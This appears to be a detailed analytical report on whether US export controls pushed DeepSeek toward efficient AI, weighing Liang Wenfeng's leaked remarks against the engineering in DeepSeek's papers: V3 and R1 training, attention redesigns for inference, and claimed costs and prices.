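News reports disagree about how far behind the US Liang said "we" were. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Levi Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months, while Zhang gives 12 to 18. They differ because Liang kept changing the number, as the transcript shows. He started with 12 months, changed it to 12 to 18, and then said 6 to 12. He then said that "simply put" it was two years, with a twentieth of America's compute, and immediately restated this as one to two years. One to two years is the best reading because it is how he summed up. It is unclear whether "we" meant DeepSeek, as Zhang understood it, or the whole Chinese industry, as Levi Li did.

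The efficiency implied by using a twentieth of the compute depends on how far a lab lags behind the leader. CSIS cites estimates that effective compute grows about 13.8-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a twentieth of the leader's compute and the same efficiency would trail by log 20 ÷ log 13.8 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months. The table shows the efficiency each of Liang's figures would imply.

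| Lag behind the American leaders | Implied efficiency relative to theirs |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.4 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 0.4 times |
| 24 months | 0.1 times |

This rough check assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that the twentieth refers to the compute behind each side's best models. Under those assumptions, a lag of one to two years would put DeepSeek anywhere from slightly more to much less efficient than the American leaders. Only the shortest lag he mentioned implies a large efficiency advantage.

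Liang wanted to work with more than a twentieth of American compute and to cut the lag to six or even three months. He thought DeepSeek might overtake the American labs in a few chosen areas, but that overtaking them in every area was unrealistic while they had more than ten times the compute.

### Liang's reasons for pursuing efficiency

The reason Liang discussed most was affordability. Li and Wen quote him as saying that a commercial company has little motive to make its models efficient, because low costs mean low prices. He said DeepSeek's staff cared about costs because they were ordinary people who knew what it was like to pay for such things. When the company cut one model's price by three quarters, employees cheered in the group chat. He added that low costs mattered especially because China was short of compute, and that he wanted the models to run on Chinese chips.

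This explains DeepSeek's low prices better than it explains its low costs. Any company that cuts its costs without cutting its prices makes more money, and Liang said he could have doubled his prices with little effect on use. Even at the lower prices, DeepSeek earned back the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he described as a sixfold return. Other companies can run DeepSeek's published models, but he said their costs were too high for them to make a profit at DeepSeek's prices.

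His second reason is much closer to induced innovation. If a model takes less compute, DeepSeek can train a larger one on the same chips. He said a big company may not think this way because it can simply add resources, but DeepSeek puts efficiency first. The shortage therefore gives its researchers a direct reason to work on efficiency. However, DeepSeek uses the compute it saves to train larger models, just as Amodei says American labs do, so it still wants more chips after every gain in efficiency.

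Liang also argued that Chinese labs had a lasting cost advantage. He said American labs had not learned to keep costs down "because they don't have to do it" (The Low Down's translation). Brookings had made the same argument 16 months earlier. This is the only one of Liang's reasons that compares China with the United States, and he is not well placed to know what happens inside American labs. Amodei, who runs one, says they find more efficient methods all the time. Liang himself estimated in 2024 that foreign labs were ahead, although that estimate concerned training, and here he was talking mainly about the cost of the service.

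Elsewhere in the transcript he offers a less flattering explanation, that being behind gives a lab more time to find clever ways of doing what others have already done. Any follower would have that advantage, with or without export controls.

DeepSeek's founder can report what he intended, but he has never run the company with unrestricted access to chips. His plans are the best hint of what it would have done. With more chips he would train larger models, and nothing he says suggests that he would stop trying to make them cheap. He already wanted to make models cheap in 2023, when the H800 was still on sale.

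### Chinese chips and the other labs

Liang came closest to saying that the restrictions had backfired when he talked about Huawei. He told the investors that Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but that everyone had to make them work because nobody could buy enough Nvidia chips. He expected the software problems to be solved within a year.

He was more cautious about the chips themselves. He said that four Huawei 950 chips matched one Nvidia GB300 and arrived two years later. Huawei had offered DeepSeek only 16,000 of them, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's, and he expected production to fall short for roughly three more years. Most of the machines DeepSeek was about to buy were still Nvidia's. On this account, any benefit to China from making its own chips is years away, and its labs have less compute until then.

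People at other Chinese labs describe a similar trade-off. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, collects impressions from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin concluded from his conversations that scarce compute had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs had reorganized around the shortage but still wanted more high-end chips. They also had to spend engineers' time adapting each model to Chinese hardware. Getting a model to run on a Huawei chip does not necessarily make it more efficient, and the argument that the restrictions backfired tends to leave out this redirected research.

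Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best, and one described them as "less than H100". Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for their most advanced models, using them through partners abroad. Several people also argued that the restrictions made AI less safe, since a lab short of compute is more likely to cut corners on testing. They were talking to American visitors about American policy, so they had a strong reason to stress the harm. But Liang made the same basic complaint in private to Chinese investors.

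Liang's comments on his Chinese rivals suggest that chip scarcity alone may not explain DeepSeek's efficiency. Ifeng Tech quotes his guess that Alibaba and Tencent pay several times as much as DeepSeek to provide a comparable service. He may be exaggerating, since they are competitors, but if he is even roughly right, companies under the same export controls ended up with very different levels of efficiency. The big companies may have felt less pressure because they had more chips, and Liang said they were getting perhaps ten times as many from Huawei. But he explained the gap by saying that large companies find this kind of work hard to organize.

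Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off US restriction lists, and removal from such lists was the most common request that Graylin and colleagues heard. Chinese contacts also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. These requests suggest that the companies living with the shortage don't regard it as an advantage. That doesn't rule out a benefit to China as a whole, since a single company might still want more chips for itself even if the shortage had pushed the whole industry into useful research.

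## Engineering record: how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on restricted chips

DeepSeek's technical papers offer a check on Liang's account because they explain many design choices in detail. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and some of its methods work around that chip's slow interconnect. But most of the compute savings came from a design that other labs already used, and DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had built a cheap cluster with slow links before the US restricted any of the chips it used.

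### DeepSeek's chips up to January 2025

DeepSeek started with High-Flyer's A100s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster High-Flyer built in 2021, with 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, in 256 servers of eight chips each, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For R1, it ran trial experiments with a smaller model on A100s, then used 512 H800s for the main training, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

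These figures describe particular training runs, and DeepSeek may have owned many more chips. SemiAnalysis's disputed estimate is about 50,000 newer chips, which CSIS breaks down as 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis also put the two companies' spending on servers at $1.63 billion. CSIS mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, and the company would have had good reason to hide doing so.

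The SemiAnalysis estimate is hard to reconcile with Liang's figure of about 20,000 H-series equivalents in May 2026. Most of those had arrived in the previous two months, so DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 before then. If each H20 counts as 15% of an H100, the newer chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate, which dates from more than a year earlier, add up to about 24,500. The numbers in the leaked transcript are unreliable, and some of the chips may have belonged to High-Flyer. Still, SemiAnalysis's larger estimate is a weak basis for any argument about how constrained DeepSeek was.

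DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that V3's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. This is the most direct evidence in the technical papers that the restrictions limited DeepSeek's compute.

DeepSeek apparently planned to have more chips and to use them economically, which hints at what it would have done without the restrictions. A full network could have done eight times as much computation in the same time, if it had scaled perfectly. DeepSeek designed this larger network to be cheap as well. It needs two layers of switches instead of three, which Zhao and colleagues estimate cuts the cost of each connection from about $7,500 to $4,390.

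### High-Flyer's thrift before the restrictions

High-Flyer could buy any Nvidia chip it wanted in 2021. It chose a version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot, instead of Nvidia's complete DGX servers. In tests by An and colleagues, servers using this version multiplied matrices at 83% of the DGX's speed, cost 60% as much, and used 40% less electricity. The network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320. The whole cluster cost about half as much as a DGX cluster of the same size.

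The main sacrifice was interconnect speed. A DGX server joins its eight A100s through NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips in the same machine, at 600 gigabytes per second. High-Flyer initially left NVLink out, partly to save money. It also gave each server one network adapter instead of the DGX's nine. That adapter carries 25 gigabytes per second, or about three for each chip. High-Flyer had therefore chosen much slower links than the US rules would later impose, since even the A800 kept NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second.

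High-Flyer's engineers made up some of the loss with software. When chips train a model on different examples, they must regularly add together the adjustments each has calculated. Nvidia's standard software for this reached 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second between High-Flyer's servers. High-Flyer's own software, HFReduce, reached 6.3 to 8.1. It does the addition on each server's CPU, so the GPUs can keep calculating. Training one image-recognition model took half as long with HFReduce as with Nvidia's software.

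DeepSeek later used the same approach for V3: it accepted a slow interconnect and kept the chips computing while data moved between them. It had learned to do this before it used the H800. An and colleagues explained the 2021 decisions in August 2024, so their account is retrospective, but the hardware they describe is hard to explain except as a way to save money. High-Flyer bought 10,000 chips while economizing on each one, so it was hardly short of them.

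The cheap design had limits unrelated to export controls. When High-Flyer began training language models, which need much more communication among chips, it added NVLink connections between pairs of A100s. An and colleagues also planned a new type of server with one network adapter for every chip.

### Mixture of experts

V3 was cheap to train mainly because it uses only a small part of the model to process each token, a piece of text that is often only a few letters long. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training sets, for every token. V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, which divides the largest part of a layer into many smaller networks, the experts. A component called a router selects a few of them for each token.

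V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three use experts. Each of those 58 layers contains 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one that every token uses. The router gives each of the 256 a score for the token, selects eight, and combines their outputs in proportion to their scores. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

A router can fail by sending most tokens to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves other chips idle. Labs usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number to each expert's score that affects only whether the expert is selected. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek found that this produced better models than penalties alone.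 The method would be just as useful on H100s.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token: two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11.5 times as much as V3. Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of active parameters, since Llama has 405 billion, about 11 times V3's 37 billion. In a more exact count that includes attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, Zhao and colleagues put V3 at about 250 billion operations per token and Llama at 2,448 billion, a ratio of just under ten.

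V3's apparent tenfold efficiency gain over Llama, which it outperformed in DeepSeek's tests, looks especially large because Llama is a very large dense model. The dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, which is under the same export controls, takes 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3.

Mixtures of experts were not new either. Researchers proposed them in 1991, and Google's GShard had applied them to large language networks by 2021. An and colleagues date the general shift towards them from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, although OpenAI has not published that model's design. In late 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral, which uses 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). DeepSeek's own contributions were the use of more and smaller experts, the expert that every token uses, and the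 new way of balancing the load.

The H800's slower communication between chips does not explain why DeepSeek chose a mixture of experts. That design saves arithmetic, which the H800 does as fast as the H100, but requires a lot of communication, which Nvidia had slowed down. A general shortage of chips would explain the choice, but so would a limited budget.

### Working around slow links

DeepSeek distributed the experts in each layer across 64 chips in eight servers. Each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. Inside a server, the data travels over NVLink, which on the H800 carries up to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. In practice, DeepSeek got about 160 in each direction. Between servers, the data travels over an InfiniBand network at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip.

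If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the network would have to carry eight copies of the token's data. DeepSeek made the router choose experts from no more than four servers. One copy goes to each server, and NVLink passes it to the right chips inside. This limit at least halves the worst-case network traffic, but it sometimes stops the router from using the experts it scored highest.

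NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as the network between servers, so a token could use an average of 3.2 experts in each server without extra delay. That allows about 13 experts across four servers, but V3 uses only eight. Even after Nvidia's cut, NVLink had capacity to spare for this task, and the tighter limit was the network between servers, which also limits companies with H100s.

Zhao and colleagues say the eight network adapters in each H800 server compensate for the chip's slower NVLink. Nine months earlier, An and colleagues had attributed the same ratio of one adapter per chip to the needs of mixture-of-experts training, and had called it comparable to Nvidia's own H100 servers. Both explanations may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence of adaptation to export controls because it is standard in H100 servers.

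Even with the limit of four servers, communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time calculating. DeepSeek overlapped the two with a schedule called DualPipe.

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different groups of chips, forming a pipeline that text moves through in batches. Each batch goes forward once to produce predictions and backward once to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. DualPipe breaks these passes into steps: computing attention, sending data to the experts, running the experts and collecting their results. It pairs a batch going forward with one going backward, so that the chips can compute for one while transferring data for the other. It also feeds in batches from both ends of the pipeline, which reduces the time that stages spend waiting for work. However, the chips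 have to hold two copies of the model's parameters.

DualPipe builds on two earlier methods: Chimera, from 2021, which fed batches in from both ends of the pipeline, and Zero Bubble, from 2023, which divided the backward pass into smaller steps. DeepSeek's formulas for waiting time allow a rough comparison if we assume that a forward pass through one stage takes one unit of time, that a backward pass takes two, half of which goes to adjusting parameters, and that pairing the passes saves no time in itself. With 16 stages, a chip then waits 45 units per training step under a standard schedule, 15 under Zero Bubble and 14 under DualPipe. Zero Bubble had already removed most of the waiting, so DualPipe's main achievement was to hide the communication. In V3's actual training, chips still waited for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each step.

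Moving the data also takes processing power. The H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, about 15%, to send, forward and receive data. It wrote some of the communication software in Nvidia's low-level instruction language to reduce interference with the other units. Nvidia's standard communication software also uses the GPU's processing units, so DeepSeek's version was unusual mainly for its careful tuning. DeepSeek considered this use of processing units inefficient and urged chipmakers to build separate hardware for the task.

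DeepSeek's clearest response to the H800's slow NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. Labs often use this method to split the calculations within each layer across several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues found this inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. To fit the model in the chips' memory without it, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them and kept other data in the servers' ordinary memory. A lab with H100s would have had less reason to use these workarounds.

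Slow communication also led to work that DeepSeek could not use. Zhao and colleagues developed a logarithmic number format to compress the data that chips send one another. In tests on models with around 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from this format could add an overhead of 50% to 100% to communication, so DeepSeek dropped it. With faster links, the company might have put that effort into something else.

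The engineering kept the chips reasonably busy. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion useful operations per second on each one, 39% of the H800's 16-bit maximum. That is respectable but not extraordinary for a large training run, and V3 did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format whose maximum speed is twice as high. The workarounds mostly prevented a slowdown. Without any overlap between communication and computation, V3's pretraining might have taken twice as long. Even then, it would have needed only about a fifth of the chip time of a dense model of Llama's size running at V3's actual speed.

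### 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek also saved time by using shorter numbers. V3 does most of its multiplication in FP8, a format with eight bits per number instead of the usual 16. This halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed of calculation. DeepSeek also used FP8 when sending data to the experts, which halved that part of the traffic.

An eight-bit number can take at most 256 different values. Software usually scales a whole grid of numbers together so that the largest just fits the format. If one number is much larger than the rest, the others become so small that they lose most of their detail or turn into zeros. DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

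The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore wrote its software to move the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the router and attention, in longer number formats. In trial runs on two smaller models, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of its value in 16-bit training.

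The H100 belongs to the same Nvidia chip generation, Hopper, and has the same precision problem, so DeepSeek's solution is just as relevant to companies with unrestricted chips. Researchers had published work on 8-bit training by 2019, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. They add that no large open model before V3 had used it in training. Their claim doesn't cover the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose training methods are mostly secret.

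DeepSeek noted that Nvidia had already announced a similar way of scaling numbers in small groups for Blackwell, its next generation of chips. Nvidia developed its version without facing a chip shortage.

### Reinforcement learning for R1

To make R1, DeepSeek took the pretrained version of V3 and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, Guo and colleagues checked answers automatically by comparing them with known solutions or running the code. They first trained R1-Zero this way, without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For R1, they added some worked examples and further rounds of training, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

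The usual algorithm, PPO, dates from 2017 and needs a second model, the value model. While the main model is still writing, the value model predicts how good the finished answer will be. It is usually about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also hard to get right for long reasoning, because the main model may later correct what it has written.

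DeepSeek used an alternative, GRPO, which it had introduced in 2024. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group average replaces the value model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

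GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs less compute, because it has no value model. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO at mathematics, but nearly matched it once Guo and colleagues had tuned it. They recommended GRPO especially for large models and "constrained resources", so a shortage of compute may have encouraged DeepSeek to develop it. But dropping the value model saves compute on any chip, and simpler forms of reinforcement learning had worked without one for decades. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, before R1, but has not published the algorithm it used.

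### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. Guo and colleagues used the same method in the expanded version of their R1 paper, which also appeared in *Nature*. R1 added $294,000, about 5% of V3's cost.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
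| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The figures are consistent with one another. Zhao and colleagues measured a speed of about 273 billion tokens per day on the 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million GPU-hours. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, but the speed is well within what an H800 can do, so secret H100s are not needed to explain the training cost.

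DeepSeek said that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs, which can take a lot of compute. To check FP8, for example, it trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger was about the size of its previous model, V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token. Each run at that size would have needed about 4% of V3's pretraining compute, so comparing the two formats would have taken about 8%. R1's figure also excludes the trial experiments on A100s.

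The figure also excludes wages, and the rent is notional because DeepSeek trained on its own cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 60,000 chips cost $1.63 billion including the servers, or roughly $27,000 per chip. At that average price, V3's 2,048 H800s would have cost around $55 million, ten times the calculated rent, though DeepSeek could keep using them afterwards. The calculated rent also excludes the value of what other models contributed to V3. DeepSeek used one of its own early R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, and the web pages in V3's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

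Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted by CSIS, considers the cost of the final run useful for judging training efficiency but misleading as the cost of a model. For the claim about export controls, this means the $5.576 million figure supports the view that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but not the view that a company could start with $6 million and produce V3.

### Three questions about each technique

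If the restrictions forced DeepSeek to invent efficient methods, those methods should be new since October 2022, make up for something the restrictions took away, and be rare among labs that could buy any chip. The table shows how each technique does on these tests. Its last column is the least certain because closed labs publish little about how they train their models.

| Technique | Did it exist before October 2022? | Does it answer a limit specific to the H800? | Did unrestricted labs use it? |
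|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes, though DeepSeek refined it | No; it needs more communication | Yes, including Google and Mistral |
| Limiting each token to four servers | Not known in this form | Partly; the main limit is the network between servers | Not known |
| DualPipe | Partly; Chimera had used a two-way schedule | Partly; the delay comes mostly from spreading experts across servers | Similar schedules, yes; DualPipe itself, not known |
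| Reserving processing units for communication | Yes in general; the tuning was new | Partly | Yes in general, through Nvidia's standard software |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism in training | Yes; it means leaving out an optional method | Yes | Not known; they had less reason to |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Yes in research, but not at this scale | No; the H100 has the same precision problem | Nvidia supported it; use by closed labs is not known |
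| Reinforcement learning without a value model | Simpler forms, yes; GRPO, no | No | Not known |

No technique clearly passes all three tests. Avoiding tensor parallelism best addresses the H800's slow interconnect, but it is a workaround that would lose much of its value on better chips. Any lab would want mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, but both were already available in some form and have little to do with the interconnect.

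The tests are strict in that a method can exist in research papers for years before anyone makes it work in a model as large as V3, and DeepSeek did much of that work itself. *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy*, a University of Virginia paper from February 2025, argues that constraints, some of them American, encouraged DeepSeek to innovate in areas that richer companies had neglected. This is plausible for the software that schedules communication, where DeepSeek's engineers cite the H800's limits. It fits mixture of experts poorly, since Google and Mistral had already worked on that method.

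The restrictions also limited how many chips DeepSeek could buy, and a company with 2,000 chips has more reason to save compute than one with 16,000. That pressure could have led DeepSeek to adopt mixture of experts or 8-bit arithmetic sooner or more thoroughly. But a tight budget creates the same pressure, and High-Flyer was already building within a budget in 2021.

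## Engineering record: how DeepSeek cut the cost of running its models

DeepSeek's most original work was on inference rather than training. Between 2024 and 2026, the company redesigned attention several times so that its models needed much less memory to generate text. The H800's memory is as large and as fast as the H100's, so if the chip restrictions prompted this work, they did so by limiting how many chips DeepSeek had.

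### Why memory limits inference

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is one operation per byte. An H800 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second), so a chip serving a single user would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

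Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads the parameters once and applies them to one token from each conversation. But each conversation has its own KV cache, so the chip has to read each one separately.

The KV cache stores keys and values from earlier attention calculations. For every token, each attention layer calculates a key, which works somewhat like a label, and a value, which holds information used in processing later tokens. When the model generates the next token, each layer compares a query with all the earlier keys and mixes the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. As Zhao and colleagues explain, storing the keys and values saves the model from recalculating them each time. However, the chip has to read the cache for every new token.

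Each layer makes these comparisons in many parallel "heads". *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so it stores 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, more than half of an H100's 80 GB. Llama already saves memory by having each group of eight query heads share one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the same conversation would take about 336 GB, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

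### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. Each layer uses a trained matrix to compress the keys and values for all heads into one short vector, and stores that vector in their place. Other trained matrices can recover the keys and values from it, but in practice the software combines those matrices with the query and works on the compressed vector directly.

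In V3, this vector has 512 numbers, and another 64 record the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

Zhao and colleagues give 516,096 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, about seven times as much as V3. Latent attention explains part of the difference, because one V3 layer stores 1,152 bytes per token and one Llama layer stores 4,096, or 3.6 times as much. The rest arises because Llama has 126 layers, about twice as many as V3.

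A chip with 40 GB left for the cache after storing its share of the model can hold 56 conversations of 10,000 tokens each at V3's cache size, but only seven at Llama's.

The extra conversations are especially useful for a mixture-of-experts model like V3. Its router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert receives only one token in 32. To give each expert about 32 tokens at once, the system has to process about 1,024 together. A small cache lets fewer chips hold that many conversations.

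### Sparse attention in V3.2

Latent attention shrinks what the model stores about each token, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

DeepSeek addressed this in V3.2, which it released in experimental form in September 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small added component, the "lightning indexer", which gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention calculation then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The full cache has to stay in memory because the indexer may select any token later.

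The indexer still has to score every earlier token. This takes much less computation than full attention, but *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the amount also grows with the square of the text's length and becomes a significant part of the total in long texts.

DeepSeek built V3.2 from its previous model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained the indexer to imitate the full attention pattern, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with sparse attention switched on. Because sparse attention was the only change to the design, comparing the two models is unusually informative about its effects. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. In an outside test of reasoning over long texts, the experimental version of V3.2 scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus, and users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena rated the two about equally.

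### Compression in V4

The V4 models of 2026 can handle a million tokens at once. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new types of attention, which alternate through most of the layers:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one. The indexer then chooses the most relevant merged entries, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.
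- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the results. For a million tokens, that leaves about 7,800 entries to compare.

Merging loses detail, so both types also use uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens. Merging also gives the indexer only a quarter as many entries to score, which partly addresses the problem that *IndexCache* raises. Developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, point out that V4 halves the memory again by using the same vector as both key and value.

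DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic V3.2 does for each new token and 10% of V3.2's KV cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common design that uses Llama's method of sharing keys and values. A 61-layer model with that design would need a cache of about 250 GB for a million tokens, so V4-Pro would need roughly 5 GB.

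These savings are for the longest texts V4 can handle, where attention accounts for most of the computation. In a short chat, V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2 because it uses a third more parameters for each token.

It is harder to tell whether compression reduced quality in V4 than whether sparse attention did in V3.2. When DeepSeek tested the models just after pretraining, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. On a long-text test, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. Both V4 models did worse than V3.2 on BigCodeBench, a programming test, scoring 56.8 and 59.2 against 63.9. But DeepSeek had also changed the training data and the method for adjusting parameters, and had trained the V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as V3. These improvements could hide any loss from compression.

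### The serving system and its theoretical profit

On 1 March 2025, after a week of technical disclosures, DeepSeek published an overview of how it ran its V3 and R1 models. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the system spread the models' experts across many servers so each expert could process more tokens at a time.

This arrangement depends on the network between servers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, V3 could write at most about 67 tokens per second for each user in ideal conditions. With Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. The comparison shows how much faster V3 could run with access to newer hardware, though the H800's slower NVLink does not explain the difference. Neither latent nor sparse attention removes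 the limit set by the network.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that DeepSeek put the cost of serving its models at $87,072 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per hour for each H800. That corresponds to 1,814 chips running around the clock, slightly fewer than the company had used to train V3. At R1's prices, the tokens served would have brought in $562,027 a day, for a profit of 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue.

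DeepSeek called this figure theoretical because V3 was priced lower than R1, users of the website and app paid nothing, and prices were discounted at night. The estimate also leaves out the cost of research and training. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stressed the difference between potential and actual profit. ChinaTalk later described the $562,027 as what R1's paid service earned on an average day, but DeepSeek had not claimed that.

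Still, DeepSeek would have covered its serving costs if it had collected only 16% of the theoretical revenue, so it could plausibly charge low prices without losing money on each token.

### What happened to prices

DeepSeek's V2 started a price war in May 2024. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million input tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to the interviewer in ChinaTalk's translation. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit, while the large companies had much higher costs and were losing money on subsidies.

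Low prices therefore don't prove low costs, and V4's prices show that a price rise doesn't prove that costs have risen. V4-Pro's original price was $3.48 per million output tokens, according to the price tracker *LLM API 公開価格*, but DeepSeek offered it at a 75% discount, for $0.87. *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026) reported in August that prices were about to rise sharply. By early September, V4-Pro's output price at peak times was $3.96, about 4.6 times the discounted price, though the model had not become 4.6 times as expensive to run.

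The September prices are in dollars per million tokens and come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). Cached input is text that the company has already processed and stored. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
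| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.40 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The August price increase weakens a comparison in the Toyota essay by Azhar and Petrovic. In the translation published by Huxiu, they wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as V4-Pro for input and 28 times as much for output, using V4-Pro's discounted price. At the September peak rates, the ratios are roughly 4 and 6.

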